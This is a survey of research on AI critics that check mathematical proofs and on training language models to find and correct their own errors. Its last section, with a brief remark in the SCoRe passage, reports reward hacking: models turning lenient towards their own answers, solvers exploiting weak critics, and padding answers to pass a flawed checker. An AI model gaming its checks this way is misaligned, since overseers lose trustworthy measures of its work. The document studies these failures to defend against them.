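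A loop can also get stuck when the grader finds gaps that the solver can't close. Keeping the highest-scoring draft may not help. A grader that can't solve the problem itself can't reliably distinguish a small gap from a fatal one, and a draft with a better idea may score lower because it exposes new difficulties.

Wu and Raghunathan, who cite this work, saw a similar pattern on mathematics problems with final answers. An untrained critic's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stagnated, and its later acceptances were no more reliable than its earlier ones.

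To help the model escape a cognitive well, Dang and colleagues have it state the doubtful step of a stalled proof as a separate conjecture. Fresh solvers, who don't see the proof, then try to prove both the conjecture and its negation. A proof of the conjecture fills the gap, and a proof of the negation shows the next solver that the approach can't work.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full method scored 55% on the 30 problems. Without the conjectures it scored 34.3%, even though it could use as many tokens on each problem as the full method had used on any single problem. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the full method reached 87.6% at about $9 per problem. Human experts graded full runs with two earlier Gemini models and largely agreed with the automatic grader, but they did not grade the run that scored 87.6%.

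### Why the most accurate grader may not be the best critic

Dang and colleagues compared graders on 1,000 solutions that people had already scored from 0 to 7. They counted a score of 6 or 7 as acceptance. The last column of the table is calculated from the graders' error rates using the RESTART formula, assuming that 20% of solutions are correct. All figures are percentages.

| Grader | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | Score bands matched | Correct share of accepted solutions |
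|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict grader | 17.2 | 26.1 | 28.1 | 52 |
| Strict grader, shown three attempts at the problem | 26.9 | 8.8 | 49.8 | 46 |
| Benchmark's grader, shown a reference solution | 31.7 | 6.2 | 59.4 | 43 |

The strict grader matched human scores least closely, but the proofs it accepted would be the most likely to be correct. It also worked better in the pipeline than the version given three attempts to read.

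Even with a reference solution, the benchmark's grader accepted nearly a third of the solutions that people had scored at 5 points or fewer. Scores that depend on this grader, including the 87.6%, may therefore be somewhat too high.

### Research problems graded by mathematicians

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions nobody has published. In the second round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026, *First Proof Second Batch*) gave ten such problems to four systems, which worked for up to 24 hours without human help. Two or three expert referees reviewed each anonymous solution and rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor or major revisions, or deserving rejection.

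At least one system earned one of the two highest ratings on seven of the ten problems. Referees repeatedly found solutions that worked through the routine parts in great detail but passed over the hardest step. Some solutions attributed a central claim to "standard arguments", or cited papers that didn't contain it. Such a proof can easily mislead a critic that gives every line equal attention, because most of its lines are fine.

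*AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that human graders found some solutions to be on the border between minor and major revisions. Depending on how those solutions are counted, the best system solved six or seven problems, and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five.

### Critics that have followed the argument

The best system in that round was ProofCouncil (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026), which is built mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. One copy of the model writes and revises the proof, and another criticises each version. The critic remembers earlier versions so that it can follow up on its objections, but the system clears the critic's memory every three rounds of review. If a critic that remembers earlier versions accepts a proof, a fresh critic must accept it too. The copy writing the proof can also consult other models or request computer calculations.

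On one problem, the critic with a history accepted an incomplete proof in seven different rounds. Fresh critics rejected it every time, and the referees later agreed with them. A critic whose history includes the author's replies to its objections may treat the remaining gaps as settled. ProofCouncil's result is stronger evidence than the earlier experiment with Claude for giving the final verdict to a fresh critic, though it comes from one problem.

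The fresh critic also made mistakes. On another problem, it accepted a wrong proof that depended on a technical claim its cited sources didn't prove. When Schmitt and colleagues later showed GPT-5.5 Pro the same proof, it partly recognised the weak point but asked only for minor revisions. It changed its recommendation to major revisions after reading the human solution. After reading the referees' reports, it agreed that the proof had never established the central claim.

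On a third problem, the critic rejected the proof in every round, although the referees considered it correct apart from minor revisions. The system submitted the proof anyway. Withholding every rejected proof would have lost ProofCouncil one of its six successes.

ProofCouncil submitted nothing on one problem because of a technical failure. Of the other nine, it solved six at about $350 each, while a single request to GPT-5.5 Pro solved four at about $12 each. The difference combines the effects of criticism, extra attempts, other models and calculations. Schmitt and colleagues noticed that the loop often kept patching one part of a proof without making progress.

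They had earlier tried the system on 30 open problems from researchers and received reviews of 21 solutions. Five were complete, two looked promising, eight made useful partial progress, and four were sound but achieved little. The last two correctly solved easier versions of their problems. The critic had misread the question in the same way as the author, so checking the proof didn't reveal the mistake.

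An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, describe another system for research proofs. Early versions used the same model to write and check proofs, but in separate calls, so the checking call had no access to the private reasoning behind the proof. It still missed subtle flaws in the model's own proofs. An and colleagues think this happened because both calls shared the same habits of reasoning.

They responded by giving the critic narrower tasks. It first compares the theorem in the proof word by word with the original problem. Then it looks up every citation and checks that the source contains the exact result. The critic goes through the argument step by step only if the proof passes these and a few other structural checks. The author has to mark the hardest original steps and write them out in full, without words such as "clearly".

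QED tested this critic on 214 proofs, with GPT-5.5 both writing and checking. The critic accepted 17, and experts confirmed all of them. So the bias reported earlier does not make a same-model critic useless, and the more focused checks probably helped. But with only 17 accepted proofs, the result is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 16% among accepted proofs. QED doesn't report how many of the other 197 were correct, so the rate of false rejection is unknown.

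QED solved five of 18 research projects, some of which included well-known open problems. On two of the solved projects, GPT-5.5 Pro alone failed in all ten attempts. When the researchers removed the rule about marking hard steps, QED proved the easier half of each result and only sketched the harder half.

### Splitting a proof into blocks

A critic may also miss a flaw because the whole proof is too much to check at once. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) borrows part of the structure of a Lean proof but keeps ordinary language. A model rewrites the proof as a series of blocks, each containing assumptions $P$, a conclusion $c$ and an argument $\pi$ from $P$ to $c$. The rewritten proof also records which blocks rely on which others, and no block may rely on itself, either directly or through other blocks.

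The critic checks each block separately, assuming that any earlier results the block uses are correct. Another step combines the critic's reports into a verdict, and the user can set how strict this step is. The system can repeat the process several times and reject the proof if any run finds an error.

In one olympiad solution, an earlier result stated that a set couldn't contain both $d$ and $-d$. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all nonzero members had the same sign. The set $\{1, -2\}$ satisfies the first statement but not the second. In a long proof, the two statements may look alike and be pages apart. The critic caught the error in the block for the lemma, where the earlier result appears beside the step that misuses it.

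Barkallah and colleagues compared checking in blocks with asking the same model to review the whole proof. On Hard2Verify, the olympiad-level benchmark by Pandit and colleagues, both methods found around 90% of the faulty steps after eight runs. Checking in blocks raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof. They also tested both methods on 100 research papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors had later corrected. Checking in blocks found more of these errors, but both methods missed roughly 40% after eight runs.

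The third test used 13 flawed proofs and three correct ones from the second First Proof round, with 24 errors taken from the referees' reports. These are the results for a single run with GPT-5.5, in percentages.

| Method | Errors found | Reports that matched a referee's error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proof | 54 | 76 |
| Separate blocks | 66 | 77 |

The test is small, and the difference amounts to about three errors. More runs raised the share of errors found by checking in blocks to 71% but barely helped the other method. The test included only three correct proofs, too few to measure how often either method would reject a correct proof.

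A model rewriting a proof may also repair an error without saying so or introduce a new one, as it can when translating a proof into Lean. Barkallah and colleagues therefore have a model compare the rewritten proof with the original and correct any differences, but this comparison also relies on a language model's judgement.

### Requiring support for every step

Most critics accept a proof if they find no flaw in it. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) reverses this default. The critic has to write out each step in more detail and list what the step depends on: statements from the proof itself, results from outside sources, and routine background. The critic must also state each outside result exactly, support it with a proof or a precise source, and confirm that it applies.

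A step stays open until the critic has justified it. The system accepts a proof only when no open steps remain, and it rejects the proof after five attempts in a row without progress. If the critic flags a step as wrong, it must give a specific reason, such as a false statement or a misused theorem, and then reconsider whether the objection is valid.

Sun tested the method on 21 proofs for problems from First Proof's first round, held in February 2026. Experts had judged 11 of the proofs valid and 10 invalid. The table gives averages over three trials.

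| Critic | Invalid proofs accepted, of 10 | Valid proofs rejected, of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4, whole proof | 2 | 3.67 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4, sentence by sentence | 1 | 2 |
| Full method | 0 | 3 |

One invalid proof presented unfamiliar mathematics in a rigorous style. All three simpler critics accepted it, and the full method rejected it. But the full method also rejected one more valid proof than the sentence-by-sentence critic did, so its overall accuracy was no higher. That trade may suit a refinement loop, where accepting an invalid proof usually does more damage than rejecting a valid one. Ten invalid proofs are too few to show that the true rate of false acceptance is near zero.

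The three rejected proofs relied on conventions that specialists leave unstated. Two divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The problem's condition allows these entries to be zero, but experts normally assume they are nonzero. A referee in the field would accept this, though an outsider might reasonably want the proof to state the assumption.

Online discussion of the problems may also have affected the results. Sun discarded runs whose logs contained references to First Proof, but couldn't rule out that the models had seen the material in training. When Sun simply asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps, it gave the correct verdict on all 21 proofs. Gemini may be a better critic or may have recognised the answers.

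### Results from late 2026

First Proof held its third round in October 2026, with ten new problems and five systems. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), wrong solutions could receive negative marks, while blank submissions and admitted partial results scored zero on correctness. This scoring rewards a system for recognising when its proof has failed. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the systems and their main models.

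| System | Main models | Problems passed, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and Astra Pro, with Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil again did better than a single request to its main model, but cost $1,888 in total, about 52 times as much. MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra and passed fewer problems than Astra alone, so a more elaborate process doesn't guarantee an improvement over a strong model. *From Solvers to Research* warns against combining these scores with those from the second round, because the problems and the grading had changed.

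Every solution by Humanize, which used the open model Kimi K3, contained major errors. Yet *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a related system with the same model solved all six problems at IMO 2026. That system's reviewer saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the reasoning behind it, and a proof counted only if Lean accepted it. Humanize's lack of a formal check can't explain the whole difference, because research problems are much harder than olympiad problems.

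Most of the results in OpenAI's October release came without a complete Lean proof. Within four days, the company withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (*On mass-produced math*, 2026) consider this normal for research at this level.

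## Training a model to find its own errors

An answer key shows that a solution is wrong, but not where it went wrong. If the key for $x^2=9$ lists 3 and −3 and a model answers "$x=3$", a program can mark the answer wrong, but it can't trace the mistake to the square-root step. Developers can therefore automatically reward correct answers and correct verdicts, but they have no automatic way to grade the critic's feedback. DeepSeek paid experts to grade criticism for its meta-verifier. Most other work on training self-correction tries to make more use of known answers and solutions.

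### Rewarding a better second attempt

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) first tried fine-tuning in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate examples in which a wrong solution to a competition mathematics problem was followed by a right one. In the best version, the model's second attempts were only 1.8 percentage points more accurate than its first. The fine-tuned models often repeated their first answer. One became better at correcting a fixed set of old mistakes but worse at correcting the new ones it made itself.

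They then tried reinforcement learning with a reward for a correct second answer. The first and second answers both improved, but the gap between them did not grow. The model had learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it, which receives as much reward on the training problems as real correction does.

Their method, SCoRe, makes that strategy less attractive. In its first stage, the model earns a reward for a correct second answer but pays a penalty if its first attempts drift from those of the original model. It can then gain mainly by changing its answer. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second,

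$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a constant, ideally above 1. With $\alpha=2$, the second attempt earns 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a correct one, and −2 for spoiling a correct one. Over both attempts, a model could earn more by getting the first one wrong on purpose. There was no sign of this, since first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus.

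The table shows results on MATH 500, in percentages. The last two columns are calculated from the reported figures.

| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.6 | 41.4 | 9.7 | 30.0 |
| Best fine-tuned version | 52.4 | 54.2 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 14.5 | 2.3 |

On a second attempt, the original model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points, while the SCoRe model's rose by 4.4. Of that 15.6-point difference, 14.4 came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. So on mathematics, SCoRe mostly taught the model when to leave an answer alone. For HumanEval's programming problems, Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro, and most of the improvement came from correcting more wrong answers. They trained for only one round of correction and warn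 that later rounds may work less well.

### Rewarding the verdict

*S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to alternate between solving and checking within one response, and to stop when a check passed. It first fine-tuned the models on a few thousand constructed examples, then compared two rewards. One gave each solution and each check's verdict +1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong. The other scored only the last solution.

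Scoring every verdict raised verdict accuracy more, but scoring only the last solution produced equal or better average results on seven mathematics benchmarks. Ma and colleagues suggest that scoring only the last solution mainly improves the verdicts that affect the final answer. A verdict on an early draft matters less if the model later corrects the draft anyway.

Ma and colleagues also noticed that models asked to check an answer tended to solve the problem again and compare results. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B checked its first answers this way, it accepted 91% of the correct ones and 43% of the wrong ones. When it examined them without solving the problem again, it accepted 83% and 32%. The second method raises the ratio $t/f$ in the RESTART formula from 2.1 to 2.6, so an acceptance is better evidence that an answer is correct. Ma and colleagues chose this method for their training examples.

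*ReVISE* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) used preference training, which teaches a model to favour one continuation over another. The model first learned to prefer a "stop" marker after a correct solution and a "refine" marker after a wrong one. In a second stage, it learned to follow "refine" with the reference solution. A Llama model with 1 billion weights trained this way scored 28.1% on GSM8K, compared with 26.2% for the best alternative. It scored only 22.6% when it learned both skills at once. Learning to repair solutions in the second stage also made the model slightly worse at judging its own answers.

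A model can earn these rewards without finding the mistake, by solving the problem again or by picking up a habit of correction, as Llama did in Tsui's fine-tuning experiment.

### Learning from a critic that has seen the solution

Wu and Raghunathan observe that a model which can't find a flaw unaided can often find it when shown a reference solution, because it then only has to compare two solutions instead of solving the problem. They use this in a method called self-trained verification, in which one model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher receives the problem, an attempted solution and the reference solution. The student receives only the problem and the attempt, and learns to write the criticism that the teacher would write.

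Let $x$ be the problem, $y$ the attempt and $y^*$ the reference solution. The student $V_\theta$ and the teacher $V^\star$ each assign probabilities to every possible verdict and piece of feedback. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, D\big(V_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y)\,\|\,V^\star(\cdot \mid x, y, y^*)\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}.$$

$D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ more. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ rewards the student for a correct verdict, and $\lambda$ is its weight. The attempts come from the solver the critic will later work with, so the student trains on the kinds of errors it will have to catch.

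The student writes its own criticism, and at each word the teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next word. Suppose the attempt is "$x=3$" and the student has written "The solution is incomplete because it omits". A teacher given the reference, which contains both roots, will favour "the negative root". Over many examples, the student can learn to check for a missing root after a square-root step, even without the reference.

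This works only if the student writes the criticism itself. When Wu and Raghunathan fine-tuned the student on finished criticism written by the teacher, refinement did not improve. They suggest that a student trained this way is never trained to continue from its own text, so once it departs from what the teacher would write, the text is unfamiliar to it.

*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (October 2026) gives another reason to train on written criticism. It examines a related method in which a teacher with the reference solution scores each token of the solver's own solution. The scores carried no useful signal at the point of the error, so the paper has the model write a critique first and uses that critique to guide the scores.

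### Results on mathematics and science

Wu and Raghunathan used Qwen3-8B as both solver and critic. They selected two groups from a large set of mathematics problems, a "Hard" group that the model solved in fewer than a fifth of 32 attempts and a "Hardest" group that it never solved. They removed test problems that closely resembled training problems, which left about 150 in each group. For each remaining problem, they ran 32 refinement loops of up to 20 rounds each.

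Final accuracy on the Hard group was 27.4% with the trained critic, compared with 20.6% with the untrained critic. On the Hardest group, the trained critic raised accuracy to 5.5%. The largest gain roughly doubled accuracy. Rewarding the critic only for correct verdicts helped slightly. Smaller critics also benefited from the full method. Accuracy on the Hard group was 26.4% with a trained critic of 4 billion weights and 21.7% with one of 1.7 billion, slightly higher than with the untrained critic of 8 billion.

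The improvement was much larger on SciKnowEval, a set of questions in chemistry, biology, physics and materials science. These are the percentages of correct answers.

| Solver and critic | Hardest | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verification | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained critic | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained critic | 21.0 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, no verification | 8.9 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, no verification | 8.0 | 23.6 |

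The comparison between the two critics is the most informative, because both worked in the same kind of loop with the same solver. The larger models made single attempts, so their scores don't show that the small model with its critic would beat them with equal compute. Qwen3-8B's starting score is low by design, because the groups contain only questions it usually or always failed.

### When scores rise and accuracy doesn't

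The untrained critic's scores rose over the rounds while accuracy did not improve, so a rising score within a loop is not evidence of progress. The trained critic's scores were more reliable. When the two critics had accepted the same share of solutions, those accepted by the trained critic were correct about three to five times as often. The share of its accepted solutions that were correct also grew as the loop ran and accepted more. Under RESTART, which draws fresh solutions instead of revising earlier ones, that share would fall on a set of problems of mixed difficulty, because the loop would accept answers to the easy problems first. Revision must therefore have improved some of the later solutions.

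Wu and Raghunathan give examples of the criticism. In one problem, the first 2,020 terms of a sequence are the numbers from 1 to 2,020, and every later term is the average of the 2,020 terms before it. The solver assumed that the sequence approaches the plain average of the first 2,020 terms and answered 1,010, but the correct answer is 1,347. The untrained critic accepted this solution, while the trained critic rejected it and identified the false assumption, though it did not explain how to find the real limit.

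The trained critic also made mistakes. Another problem was to find the correction for a watch that loses two and a half minutes a day. The critic marked the solver's figure of 140 hours as wrong, then calculated 140 hours as the correct figure. It then wrote that the correction should depend on the actual elapsed time, which does point towards the solver's mistake. Some of this confusion may come from the training method. The teacher is given the correct answer and told that the solver's is wrong, while the student has to learn to write similar criticism without that information.

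### Separating the verdict from the feedback

The trained critic could help by better judging when to stop the loop or by giving the solver better advice. Wu and Raghunathan's test with perfectly accurate verdicts measures the value of the advice alone. On the Hard group, the untrained critic's feedback added 5.2 points over a bare rejection, and the trained critic's feedback added a further 3.2 points.

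So a critic with no special training could provide more than three fifths of the 8.4-point benefit, as long as something else decided when to stop. This suggests that poor verdicts were a large part of the untrained critic's failure. Rewarding verdicts alone did little, but such training doesn't guarantee perfect verdicts. A critic could learn to predict the label from clues such as how difficult the problem looks, without learning to find errors. Imitating detailed criticism gives it much more to learn from than one accept-or-reject label per solution.

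### Training the solver inside the loop

Wu and Raghunathan next trained the solver to use the criticism. They began with a version of Qwen3-8B that ordinary reinforcement learning could no longer improve. In each training episode, the solver wrote a solution, received feedback from the trained critic and revised its work. They kept the critic's weights fixed and rewarded the solver according to whether its final answer matched the key.

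The accuracy of the solver's first attempts, made before any feedback, also rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on the Hardest group and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the Hard group. Continuing ordinary reinforcement learning for the same number of steps brought no gain. When the critic was also present at test time, accuracy on the Hardest group reached 27.3%, compared with 16.1% for the solver that continued ordinary training.

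The next table compares several ways of training the solver, with both groups pooled. In the second row, the solver learned to continue from the first half of a reference solution. All figures are percentages.

| Training | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| Continuing a partial reference solution | 29.1 | 38.5 |
| In the loop, with the solver's own criticism | 29.8 | 39.4 |
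| In the loop, with the trained critic | 31.2 | 43.3 |

Training with the solver's own criticism produced 6.1 of the 7.5 points gained on first attempts, so most of that gain came from training in the loop and not from a better critic. One possible explanation is that ordinary reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce on a problem the solver never gets right, whereas a few rounds of revision may occasionally succeed. The critic's quality mattered more in later rounds, where the difference between the last two rows grew to 3.9 points, from 1.4 on first attempts.

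Refinement worked better than drawing fresh solutions and using the critic to choose among them for the original model and the one trained in the loop, whereas it worked worse for the solver that had received only ordinary reinforcement learning on first attempts. Wu and Raghunathan conclude that the solver trained only on first attempts had never learned to use feedback.

### Does learning to check improve solving?

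*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* reported that getting better at solving problems does little to improve a model's self-checking. It also tested whether learning to self-check improves solving. It trained three Qwen2.5 models only to judge their own solutions, with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions in each batch, and trained other copies only to solve problems, for the same number of steps. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and average response length in tokens.

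| Weights (billions) | Trained to solve, accuracy (%) | Length | Trained to judge, accuracy (%) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20.2 | 1,604 | 21.7 | 1,227 |
| 3 | 28.5 | 3,273 | 29.5 | 1,936 |
| 7 | 38.9 | 4,458 | 38.4 | 1,152 |

On average, the models trained to judge solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, with shorter responses. The researchers suggest that these models check when they have reason to and skip pointless rechecks. But Ma and colleagues noticed that models often check an answer by solving the problem again, so training to judge may also partly train them to solve. The models trained to judge also did worse on hard problems. On AIME 2025, the largest model scored 11.7% after training to judge and 18.1% after training to solve.

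Training to solve did not reliably improve judgement. When the models judged solutions by a DeepSeek-R1 model, training to solve lowered the 3-billion-weight model's accuracy from 59.8% to 55.2%, while training to judge raised it to 65.7%. For the largest model, the two kinds of training gave similar accuracy, 68.8% and 69.5% respectively, so it is unclear whether the asymmetry would persist in much larger models. Alternating between the two gave the best average solving accuracy for the smallest and largest models, at 22.7% and 40.3%.

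This success with verdicts alone does not necessarily contradict Wu and Raghunathan's weak result, because the two experiments measured different things. The researchers who trained models to judge measured how well a model solved problems and judged solutions, while Wu and Raghunathan measured how much a model's criticism helped on problems it could barely solve. The former also discarded every question on which all of a model's answers were wrong, and Wu and Raghunathan most wanted the critic to help on those questions.

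### Turning near misses into exercises

*REVES* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a model directly to revise its drafts. If a model makes two wrong attempts and then a correct one, reinforcement learning on the whole run gives credit to all three. REVES instead turns each draft from a successful run into two separate exercises. In one, the model revises the draft, and in the other, it judges whether the draft is correct. The model makes a new set of exercises in each training cycle because it learns little from mistakes it no longer makes.

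The method rests on a formula for the chance that a loop with accurate verdicts succeeds:

$$J = \sum_z \rho(z)\,V(z).$$

Here $z$ is a situation in which the model must write an attempt, such as a problem with a wrong draft and the feedback on it. $\rho(z)$ is the average number of times the loop reaches that situation, and $V(z)$ is the chance that the next attempt is correct. If a first attempt succeeds 30% of the time and a revision 20% of the time, the model solves the problem within two attempts $0.3 + 0.7\times0.2 = 44\%$ of the time. Doubling the revision's success rate raises this to 58% without changing the first attempt, so training that scores only first attempts does not directly reward better revision.

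Qwen2.5-7B revised its programs for LiveCodeBench problems up to 32 times, using the results of public tests. It scored 29.5% after training with REVES, 25.5% after reinforcement learning on whole runs and 23.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. First attempts scored about the same, at 18% to 19%, so the gain came from revision.

Parallel sampling did about as well as revision, though. Sampling many programs from the REVES model and selecting one reached 29.3%. With the model from ordinary reinforcement learning, sampling reached 27.8% and revision 23.0%. The REVES training thus brought revision level with sampling on this benchmark, whereas the 3-SAT model learned to beat even perfect selection among its samples.

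Results on mathematics depended heavily on whether an answer key or the model's own confidence determined when to stop. With the answer key, up to 32 attempts solved 94.7% of MATH 500, compared with 85.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. With confidence-based stopping and up to four attempts, accuracy was 76.2%, slightly below the 76.8% of a single attempt. On AIME 2025, however, confidence-based stopping raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.1%.

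Liu and colleagues also tested the two kinds of exercise separately on AIME 2025. With an answer key and up to four attempts, the model scored 13.4% without extra exercises, 16.5% after revision exercises alone, 10.3% after checking exercises alone and 21.2% after both. Checking exercises therefore helped only when combined with revision exercises.

Training on corrections does not always help. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol marked errors in solutions by small Qwen3 models and wrote repair instructions. A teacher with the reference solution then wrote corrections, and the researchers kept those that reached the right answer. Training on these corrections did not consistently improve accuracy, whether the models started from the error or from the beginning of the problem. The test could have missed a modest benefit because it used only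 20 to 25 held-out questions, and the models already answered about 90% of them correctly.

### Better checking without training

A fixed procedure can do some of what training tries to teach. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changes how models check their solutions without changing their weights. The system turns a solution into an ordered list of claims and tests them one by one, using mathematical software where exact calculation would help. It stops at the first claim that fails, describes the evidence, and has the model rework the solution from there.

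Some claims concern completeness. In an example from Zou and colleagues, a solution finds two roots of an equation, and substitution confirms both. The system also checks whether the solution found every root of an intermediate equation, $x^2=4$, which reveals the missing one. A critic needs the same check for "$x=3$" in the running example. Zou and colleagues prove that an accepted solution is correct and complete if the claims cover everything the problem requires and every check is reliable. The proof assumes both conditions, and language models have to meet them.

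With the new method, the average accuracy of four models from 2026 on 170 competition problems rose from 42.2% to 63.8%, compared with 50.3% for Self-Refine. Across the four models, the method corrected 152 wrong answers and made only 5 correct ones wrong. A rival method that also used Python reached 49.4%, so access to Python doesn't explain the whole gain. However, the token budgets were unequal. With one DeepSeek model, the new method used about 89,000 tokens per problem and Self-Refine used about 36,000.

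### Does the skill carry over to new subjects?

Wu and Raghunathan's recipe also worked in science, but they trained a critic for that field and did not test whether one trained on mathematics could find errors in chemistry. They leave programming, open-ended reasoning and larger models as open questions.

Ma and colleagues tested models on other subjects after training them only on mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 37.9% to 61.6% on a set of logic problems, and from 61.1% to 90.8% on questions that require several facts. Much of this apparent transfer could be ordinary improvement in answering questions, since the starting point was a base model, which often answers badly because it has not learned to follow instructions. The developer's instruction-trained version, without this self-correction training, also scored 61.6% on the logic problems and reached 81.2% on the multi-fact questions.

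REVES offers somewhat cleaner evidence. After training only on mathematics and programming, its models did better than the comparison models on small Sudoku grids and on the puzzle of placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. A program told the models when to stop, so the results show that the ability to revise carried over, but not whether the ability to judge did.

A program can check the answers in all these subjects. Self-trained verification also needs reference solutions, which may be harder to use where many different solutions are acceptable. For example, a correct proof can look nothing like the reference proof, and a teacher that treats every difference as an error would train its student to reject correct work.

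### Learning to satisfy the critic

A model rewarded by a critic can improve its work or exploit the critic's mistakes. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a model that acts as its own critic, using the same weights for both roles. Its reward rises when its answers get better, but also when its judgement gets more lenient, and training does not distinguish between the two. The model can therefore drift towards approving everything. Without a safeguard, 400 steps of this training lowered its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, by about 19 points.

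A separate critic has no direct incentive to become lenient, but a solver can still learn to exploit the critic's weaknesses. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) used a small trained critic to reward answers to mathematics problems. The critic had done well on a fixed test, but after about 450 training steps its rewards diverged from GPT-4o's judgements, and the solver's accuracy later collapsed. A test on ordinary solutions could not have revealed this problem, because the solver had not yet learned to produce solutions that fooled the critic.

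*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured the effect by comparing a flawed critic with an exact checker. A model had to name the features that determined a decision. The flawed critic checked only whether the named features were sufficient, so the model could pass by naming too many. In one case it named eight when only three mattered. The critic's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact checker raised the true score to 0.871.

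SCoRe, S2R, REVES and Wu and Raghunathan's training in the loop avoid the most direct form of this problem because their rewards come from known answers or tests. In Wu and Raghunathan's loop, the solver reads the critic's feedback, but the critic's approval earns no reward if the final answer is wrong. However, a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning still earns the full reward.

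Proofs in ordinary language have no answer key, and about three quarters of the reward for DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs came from a critic. Developers who train this way need to regularly compare the critic's scores with those of a judge outside training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* did this by having GPT-4o grade answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. This showed that the rewards had stopped tracking correctness.
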